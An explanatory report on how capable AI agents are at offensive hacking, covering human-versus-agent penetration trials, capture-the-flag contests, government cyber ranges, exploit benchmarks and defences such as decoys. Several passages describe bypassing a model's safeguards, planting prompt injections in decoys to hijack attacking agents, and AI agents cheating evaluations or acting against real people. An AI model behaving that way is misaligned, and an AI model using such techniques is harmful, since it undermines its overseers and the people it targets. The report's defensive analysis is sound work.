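Working through text also gave the agents an advantage. Six professionals found a weakness in a server's remote-management controller, which had a modern web page. An older controller had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that browsers refused to load the page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a command-line tool that could ignore the problem. Nobody had intended the browsers' refusal as a defence, but it stopped the people and not the agents. The bicycle company may well have a forgotten printer or router that it considers unreachable for the same reason.

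Lin and colleagues then investigated why ARTEMIS had missed some of the flaws that people found. They gave the GPT-5 version up to two hours to find each of four missed flaws at each of five hint levels, ranging from a detailed description to just the machine's name. It found the right flaw in 8 of the 20 trials, and found each of the four at least once. The researchers concluded that ARTEMIS had mostly failed to recognise the flaws and could exploit them once it knew what to look for. If so, an attacker with some inside knowledge could already have used ARTEMIS to exploit flaws it missed on its own.

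### What an hour of work costs

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS, which came seventh, cost $18.21 an hour to run, and the mixed version, which came second, cost $59. The average American penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour, so the mixed version cost about as much as a person. The paper's abstract compares the human wage with the cost of the seventh-place version.

Over ten hours, the GPT-5 version cost about $30 per valid finding and the mixed version about $66. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, which at $60 an hour comes to $87 per finding. These figures leave out the cost of checking false reports, which matters more to a company buying a penetration test than to an attacker.

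None of these figures accounts for the consequences of getting caught. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Eight sub-agents probing at once might attract more attention than one careful person, but the trial could not measure this. The trial was also shorter than most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks.

### Where experts would have chosen differently

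Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied the agents' decisions more closely. They work at a cyber defence test centre of the Singapore Armed Forces and wanted to know whether existing agents could plan attacks for a training exercise. They ran Cochise, a specialised attack tool, and OpenHands, a general coding agent, three times each on the exercise's 46-machine network. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both mapped the network well, but Cochise never broke in. OpenHands broke in on every run but never got beyond the first machine.

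The researchers then compared each failure with what they would have expected of a skilled tester:

- **Assuming instead of testing.** Cochise rejected an exploit because the version number did not match. An expert would have tried it, since mismatched versions sometimes work anyway.
- **Searching narrowly.** Cochise kept working on minor leaks from one web server and ignored other machines. OpenHands scanned only one internal subnet.
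- **Reacting late.** OpenHands lost its connection eight times over the three runs. Each time it broke in again by the same method and went back to exploring, when an expert would first have made the connection stable.

No expert attacked the network alongside the agents, so the comparison is with the researchers' own idea of good practice. Experts under pressure may also fall short of that standard, as the forgotten directory server suggests.

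Another study found agents searching too widely rather than too narrowly. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* gave three 2025 models ten challenges based on real weaknesses. The agents solved nine of them, as SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* reported, but they did worse when nobody told them where to start. Irregular found that they then jumped from one part of a site to another without digging into promising leads, while a human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. Cochise focused too early, but in both cases the agent was bad at judging which leads deserved more time.

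A better scaffold can supply some of this judgement. Tung and colleagues later built AEGIS, which tests each exploit on the real machine before relying on it in a plan. After repeated failures, a second model looks for faulty assumptions. The system cut the time needed to prepare an exercise from months to days, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. But AEGIS had full access to every machine on the network, which an intruder would not have, so it is unclear how much the design would help a real attacker.

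### Hacking competitions

Competitions have more participants. In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers hide a piece of text called a flag in each challenge, and a team submits the flag to prove it has broken in. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, invited AI teams to two contests open to people. Anthropic entered Claude in seven events during 2025.

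| Contest in 2025 | AI entrant | Solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March | Best of seven agents | 19 of 20 | 20th of 403 |
| PicoCTF, March (for high-school students) | Claude | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March | Best of four agents | 20 of 62 | 859th of 8,129 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Claude | None | – |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Claude | None | – |
| Airbnb, June (by invitation) | Claude | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

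Rankings among registered teams overstate how well the AI teams did, because many teams register and then solve nothing. Twentieth place in AI vs. Humans was in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge. Doing well at an easy event is also weak evidence of doing well at a hard one. Claude placed in the top 3% at PicoCTF. A few weeks later it solved nothing at PlaidCTF, where about 70% of teams also solved nothing.

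Petrov and Volkov had expected the agents to do much worse. They had chosen the challenges so that their own older agent would solve about half, but four of the seven entrants solved 19 of the 20. One of those teams had spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another only 17. This shows how hard it is to get a model to perform at its full ability in a test, which is called elicitation. Petrov and Volkov estimated from the Cyber Apocalypse results that agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a typical participant an hour.

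By November 2025, people and AI agents were competing together in security contests. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report from a company that runs such contests and sells security training, compares 120 teams that supervised AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Averaged over the 36 challenges, the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, and among the top 5% of each group it was 1.69 times as high. Teams chose whether to use an agent, so part of the difference may come from the teams themselves. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

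Agents can also make up for a lack of hacking skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that, in an in-person contest, people who knew little about hacking but a lot about using AI got competitive scores, while people with moderate hacking skill who were new to AI solved few challenges. The bicycle company's threat model assumes that there are few skilled attackers, and it may need to include people whose skill is in directing agents.

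### Results from 2026

The models in most of these trials are now more than a year old. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, show how quickly a comparison with humans can go out of date. In an earlier study by RAND, a US research organisation, people had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and almost none of them solved the harder challenges. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge, though a person still had to step in when a process hung. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from replacing a chatbot that advises with an agent that acts, but an attacker benefits from both.

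Language models were slower to catch up with people in the hardest hacking contests. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reported in April that agents working alone still couldn't solve most challenges at events such as DEF CON, and that those challenges decided who won. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reported that an AI entrant finished 18th in the July final of Codegate, a contest in Seoul. The final had 20 teams, according to *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박, 2026). But how teams combined several AI models did much to decide the winner, so the entrant was competing against people who also had AI.

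Human teams that compete without AI are becoming hard to find. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at the company's 2026 contest for businesses had declared agent accounts. The median solve came 13.8 hours after the start, down from 26.1 hours in 2024, and the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two to 15. The contests also differed in other ways, and the company doesn't claim to know how much of the change came from AI.

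In mid-2026, models still seemed weak at choosing where to spend effort, at least against strong human teams, but that may have changed by the end of the year. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that, by December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range (a practice network for testing attacks) that the AI Security Institute had built. Nobody seems to have repeated the university trial with such models, so it is hard to say whether graphical interfaces would still cause trouble. Lin and colleagues expected better computer-using agents to remove much of that problem.

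### What the trials can measure

How long a model kept working depended heavily on its scaffold. Codex, running GPT-5, stopped work on the university network in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent stopped in just under two hours. ARTEMIS, also running GPT-5, continued for 16 hours. The human professionals kept submitting flaws throughout their ten hours, so testing Codex alone would have made models seem less persistent than people.

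Agents did not always make more progress by working longer. At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, then solved only two more in the next two days. In a contest about defending networks, one server played an animation of an aquarium, drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled Claude's working memory, and the scaffold summarised it for a fresh copy of the model, which then forgot that it was trying to log in. Trials can record these hours, but they provide little evidence of how long a criminal would pay for an agent that was making no progress.

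Creativity is harder to measure. Hack The Box calls it "a human stronghold", citing three challenges that no AI team solved and a drop in the AI-assisted teams' advantage from 3.89 times on medium challenges to 2.97 times on hard ones. A hard challenge may need an original idea, but it may also need patience or specialist knowledge. Every contest challenge also has at least one solution that its author already knows.

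The university trial gave participants little chance to show originality. On Lin and colleagues' detection scale, a 4 means that someone can find the flaw with public tools or a fair amount of manual work, and a 6 means that finding it takes a simple custom script or a combination of flaws. Only one of the 69 valid human findings scored above 4, and none of the agents' findings did. Many of the findings were default passwords, missing logins or old software.

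The same ratings are more informative about reliance on **known techniques**. People and agents both achieved most of their goals with methods that anyone could look up. When Petrov and Volkov asked the fastest human teams how they had kept up with the agents, the players credited years of practice with standard techniques. So a defender who sees only known techniques in a log can't infer much about whether the attacker is a model.

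Trials measure **speed** better than any other trait, but the results vary a lot with the task. In Hack The Box's November contest, the top 5% of AI-assisted teams solved challenges about four times as fast as the top 5% of human teams, measured by median time. In AI vs. Humans, several copies of Claude working on different challenges kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. The advantage was much smaller on the university network, where the better version of ARTEMIS made nine valid findings in ten hours against a median of 6.5 for the professionals, and usually went longer between submissions. The bicycle company would most like to know how long an attacker needs to get from the first login to the customer database, but the university trial had no such target, and the agents that Tung and colleagues tested never got past the first machine.

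## Laboratory tests repeated on successive models

Each trial against professionals compared them with the models available at the time. To see how attackers change, a laboratory can give successive models the same network, instructions, scaffold and token budget. Because the network hasn't changed, a new model that gets further than the last one is either a better attacker or was lucky. A company that leaves its defences unchanged for a year is in a similar position, but it usually doesn't find out how much further the latest attackers could get.

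The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, and later built cyber ranges. No model could solve its expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

### Thirty-two steps through a company network

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. Its designers built in a 32-step attack route, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with network access and an objective, works without human help, and may use up to 100 million tokens.

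The table below combines AISI's own results with those in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 11 | None |
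| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US models | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed doubled in the five months from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, which was the first model to finish. Some steps are much harder than others, so this doesn't mean Mythos Preview is twice as good an attacker. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The step count doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

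Ten runs per model is also a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing each run, the later one would still finish at least three more runs than the first about 13% of the time. The improvement was probably real, though. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version also finished Cooling Tower, a range involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done. Anthropic had not changed the model's name, so a defender tracking only model names would have missed the difference.

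According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attack skills are increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, so developers do not have to train models specifically for hacking to get these results. If AISI is right, a threat model has to allow for stronger attackers whenever ordinary coding agents improve.

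### Larger token budgets

Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more tokens. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At $85 a run, an attacker whose model succeeded one time in ten would pay about $850 per success. Twenty hours of a penetration tester's time would cost $1,200 at the university trial's rate of $60 an hour.

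These results are more informative about persistence than the early trials, in which some models used their extra turns to repeat the same mistake. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes AISI tests in which newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. Extra tokens helped most on tasks where the agent could check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. They helped very little where feedback was late or missing, and on a medical benchmark every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Hacking gives an agent plenty of feedback, because it can see, for example, whether a login worked. A defender who can delay or hide that feedback may therefore reduce the benefit of persistence.

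The budget also limits what a test can detect. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as a power law of the time a human expert needs. A fixed budget therefore makes long tasks look impossible when the agent has only run out of tokens. But if each new model got a larger budget, testers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself. AISI has since tested models at much larger budgets, and warns that a single score doesn't show how much computing the agent was allowed.

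### How long a task a model can finish

A cyber time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes half the time. The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that first used it for software tasks. Researchers time experts on many tasks, or ask them for estimates, then run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve. A simple version is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time t, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Some researchers prefer the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of h, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

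*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes one of the first estimates, from June 2025, which drew on five benchmarks and gave each model a single attempt. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a study with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus then gave one model a larger budget on the tasks it had failed, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

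| Study | Model | Success rate | Tokens per task | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best of June 2025 | 50% | – | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2.5 million | 16 minutes | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 million | 3.1–3.2 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
| Lyptus, failed tasks rerun | GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 10 million | 10.5 hours | – |

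The studies' doubling times are much closer than their horizons. Peters's six minutes and Lyptus's three hours are about five doublings apart, but only about eight months separate the models. That would be a doubling every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. The studies used different tasks and set-ups, so a horizon from one can't serve as the starting point for another. Even within a single study, rerunning the same model with five times the budget more than tripled its horizon.

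AISI's estimate of the doubling time has shortened. In November 2025 the institute estimated eight months, or slightly less than a threefold increase per year. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase per year. Leaving out any one model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks.

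Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether a faster trend had begun. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit, which it had kept low partly so that models would fail often enough to measure. Without failures on long tasks, AISI cannot tell at what task length success rates start to fall. Few experts had timed the longest tasks, so the lengths assigned to them are also uncertain. By the end of October 2026, AISI had listed no newer cyber horizon on its blog, so the published trend does not include GPT-6 Astra.

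### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes two older benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, as essentially saturated by Mythos Preview. A test can be saturated at scores below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym had descriptions too vague to show which flaw was meant, so even a perfect attacker might not get full marks.

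Saturated benchmarks can also make unequal models look equal. In May, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cited AISI's finding that the two models were comparable. Epoch AI later argued that Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. Some of the first comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and many benchmarks were too easy to show the difference.

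Models have quickly solved harder benchmarks. ExploitBench tests them on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with standard protections switched on. In July, the most capable models achieved full control on an average of 20. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 100%.

The Last Ones was also getting too easy by the summer, so AISI built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest of them, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing it, and its chief executive expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did.

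| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title is the time of the best single run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would do this about 5% of the time. Still, the range went from stopping every attempt by a model released in July to stopping none by models tested before the end of the year. This is the sudden kind of expiry, in which p jumps. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different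 instructions, so the real jump may be smaller.

A mistake in the set-up also helped the models. They had no login credentials, but at the start they could reach more internal systems than AISI had intended, as if they had already gained a foothold. The result is therefore stronger evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

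If a criminal could sell the bicycle company's customer database for $2,000, attacking it at $168 an attempt would break even with a success rate of only about one in twelve. But a criminal can't simply buy access to the same attacker, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and OpenAI says it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards.

### New flaws, mostly of familiar kinds

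A cyber range with a planted attack route can't show much more of a model's creativity than a contest challenge can. Searching real software for unknown flaws is a better test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's selected partners in its Project Glasswing programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

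Public records are a better guide than the total to the share of flaws that are real. Epoch AI counted high-severity and critical flaws from 21 notable organisations in the standard public catalogue, where an entry usually means that the software's maker has accepted the flaw. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. This confirms that defenders were finding many more real flaws, but not that they needed Mythos Preview to find them. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

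Schneier and Lie also pointed out that outsiders did not know how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. There is a small piece of evidence from curl, a data transfer program that is among the most heavily audited software in the world. The model reported five flaws in curl, but only one was real, and it was of low severity. The maintainers still considered this few false alarms, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also reported few in its own code.

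The two views are compatible, because the share of false alarms depends on how many real flaws are left to find. If a model raises four false alarms in each large program, they make up 80% of its reports when one real flaw remains and about 4% when a hundred remain. Mythos Preview can also check many of its own reports by building an exploit, which proves that the flaw is real. This helps an attacker more than a slightly better search would, because working through false reports takes human time.

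Most of the flaws seem to be of familiar kinds. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers but said the model had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability. Some of the bugs had survived for years in heavily tested software, even though people and tools had examined the code. The curl maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found almost nothing that those had missed.

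Smaller models may be able to do part of this work. Aisle, a security start-up, says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in the right piece of code is easier than finding that piece among millions of lines, but an attacker with a cheap model could try many pieces or write a scaffold to select them. Schneier also pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well as the leading ones when its user provided more scaffolding.

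Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile devices. One, in a popular database system, was a memory-corruption flaw, a kind of mistake programmers have been making for decades.

How models combine steps is better evidence of creativity. When AISI's engineers had models look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform, one model found, for under £150 in tokens, a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. AISI says the path was understandable but unintuitive, and that a routine review would have been unlikely to find it.

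On Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. Defenders can therefore no longer assume that a model attacker will be stuck once known techniques fail, though showing how often models succeed this way would require tests on many more networks.

### How far open-weight models trail

How quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones affects how soon ordinary criminals can use a given skill with no developer able to monitor or ban them.

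Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated this delay using Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, an index that combines results from many security benchmarks. An index of this type gives each model m an ability Cₘ and each benchmark k a difficulty Dₖ, and fits them so that

expected score = σ(aₖ(Cₘ − Dₖ)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and aₖ says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. When Epoch AI described the index in June, it drew on about fifteen benchmarks and adjusted for tasks that seemed impossible. Lee and Barry found that GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model in October, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier.

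AISI used a simpler method in July and looked for earlier closed models with similar results on its own tests. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on narrow tasks, but on the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The two groups' figures are close enough to make half a year a reasonable planning assumption, but not for every skill. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, only three months after Mythos Preview first did, yet it never achieved full control on ExploitBench.

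The delay also lasts only until the next good model is released. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also judged the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users could install the update, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The bicycle company installs fixes only once a month, so the speed of these exploits matters more to it than the model's place on an index.

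### What the ranges leave out

The tests leave out some features of real systems. Zero Energy has no cloud services or real users and is smaller than most corporate networks, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its attempts revealed little about its skill with that equipment. The later version completed the test three times, which is some evidence that models can attack industrial systems, but weak evidence that they could attack a thirty-year-old controller whose manual exists only on paper.

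Repeated tests can also become less comparable without anyone intending it. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating can inflate a score. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests after agents acted against real people, then tightened controls on internet access. The same model may do worse when it can't look things up online.

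The largest omission from these tests is a defender who reacts. The Last Ones has no defensive tools, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Zero Energy has automatic security controls, but nobody was watching the alerts or trying to remove the intruder. In the formula for an attacker who may get caught, d is close to zero in both. If each of the 32 steps on The Last Ones carried a 5% chance of an alarm that ended the attack, a model that otherwise always finished would finish only 19% of the time. It might do better by working more quietly, but these ranges have not rewarded that. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges.

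## Experiments that test a defence against model attackers

A cyber range shows how far an attacker got, but seldom which defence slowed it down. Finding that out requires attacking the same target twice, once with the defence and once without it. The bicycle company can hardly run this experiment on its live shop, but researchers have run it in laboratories, mostly during 2026, on software protections, decoys and the safeguards on AI models.

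### Software protections switched on and off

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine inside Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. An agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, then has two hours to build an exploit that runs unauthorised code. A second model checks that the exploit uses the assigned flaw.

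The researchers first ran every task with the usual protections off, then reran each model's successes with them on. The protections include address randomisation, a sandbox around V8's memory, and secret values that reveal when an attacker has overwritten part of a program's memory.

| Model | Exploits, protections off | Exploits, protections on | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
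| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The protections stopped most exploits by every model, but a smaller share of those by the stronger models. A defender who tested them only against the four weakest models would have seen the number of exploits fall from 38 to zero and might have concluded that the protections were hard barriers.

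The drop is probably somewhat exaggerated. Each model had one attempt per task, so a few of the first successes were lucky and would have failed on a rerun even with the protections still off. If Mythos Preview could repeat only 80% of its successes, chance would explain about 31 of the 112 exploits it lost. Nobody reran the tasks that a model had failed the first time, which creates an error in the other direction. The protections were also switched on together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

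Which protections look strongest depends on the attacker. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its browser exploits and 23% of its exploits against ordinary programs, while GPT-5.5 kept 11% of its browser exploits and 36% of its kernel exploits. The counts are small (GPT-5.5 went from 22 kernel exploits to eight), but they are a reason to name the attacker when ranking defences.

Mythos Preview also benefited more from extra time than Opus 4.6 did. In a separate run with a six-hour limit, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour. A protection that delays an attacker by three hours would therefore have slowed Mythos Preview but made no difference to Opus 4.6, which had already almost stopped making progress.

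The benchmark also gives some evidence of creativity. Mythos Preview got its code to run on 226 targets, and on 69 of them it used a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually an agent came across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it judged the assigned flaw useless and searched for another.

### A browser sandbox that stays on

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far each model got in exploiting 41 flaws in V8 with all of V8's protections on. The models received the patch for each flaw, so the benchmark tests attacks on people who haven't updated. Each model had three runs of 300 turns per flaw, and its best result counted.

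The important protection here is the V8 sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects. An attacker who has corrupted memory inside the sandbox still has to escape it.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some reach outside it | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
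| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The other three models triggered some flaws but got no further. However, GPT-5.5 achieved full control of one flaw when it used OpenAI's command-line tool as its scaffold.

Most models got no further than the sandbox, and many stopped with turns left, so more turns would probably not have helped. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had some control inside the sandbox, and it usually went on to take full control. The same sandbox almost completely stopped the other eight models tested that spring.

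Complexity alone had protected at least one of these flaws from human attackers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee's account of a plan for a more reliable exploit, which he and another expert had once discussed but dropped as too complicated. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan without any public description to copy. This is one case, but it is a fairly clear example of friction failing as a defence, because the experts already had the idea and the amount of work had put them off.

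By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on this benchmark. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company worried that the model might have seen the flaws in its training data, so it built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on the new set. Astra may have remembered some of the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. While working on the new set, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, so installing every available fix would not have stopped those attacks.

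### Decoys that rely on fooling the model

The company could also plant a decoy, such as a fake administrator password in a file that no employee has reason to open. Decoys have worked well against people. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with 130 professional testers, where just hearing that decoys might be present reduced the testers' progress, even when they couldn't tell which machines were fake.

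Some defenders exploit the fact that an agent reads whatever a server sends it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini et al., 2024) presents Mantis, a system that sets up decoys such as fake file servers and adds text to their replies that a person would not see but an agent may take for an instruction. This technique, called prompt injection, can send the agent off course or even get it to give the defender access to the attacker's own computer.

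*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), protected eleven practice machines by exploiting weaknesses such as models' biases and limited memory, and mostly avoided planted instructions. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the paper reported a 100% success rate.

Newer models are much harder to mislead with planted text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for an older model. If a defender planted 100 such texts, and the model resisted each one independently at these rates, at least one would mislead the older model 98% of the time and Astra 19% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of these attacks.

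The developers trained their models to resist hostile instructions because customers' agents read emails and web pages that may contain them. The same training protects a criminal's agent from Mantis. A defence that exploits a model's present weakness is therefore likely to stop working. If the weakness also harms paying customers, the developer has a strong reason to remove it and won't tell the people relying on it, whose decoy will look the same afterwards. An attacker can also switch to a model that never had the weakness, but switching models won't help if there is no network path to the target.

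An attacker's model can sometimes get better at spotting decoys through better instructions alone. Cordeiro and colleagues gave three open-weight models, each with about 30 billion parameters, a network containing real services and three popular open-source honeypots. The experiment covered eleven arrangements over twelve rounds. In half the runs, the instructions also explained the known signs of these honeypots. The models identified 19% of the decoys without that explanation and 97% with it, and mistook the one real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. The signs appeared about equally often in both halves, so the models without the explanation had the evidence but failed to interpret it.

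Those honeypots and their giveaways are public. No list of known giveaways would cover a decoy that the bicycle company built for itself, though the unaided models identified some decoys from oddities such as a login that accepted nonsense passwords. Decoys can also waste an agent's time without deceiving it. On 62% of the decoys, PentestGPT, an older attack scaffold, either got stuck or reported on services it had never reached.

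An agent that recognises a decoy can save its tokens for something else. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent, unlike a fixed script, can use signs of deception to reconsider whether a machine is worth the effort. That would make attackers a little more selective again, like Herley's attacker, who chooses targets because effort is limited.

### Decoys on the attacker's path

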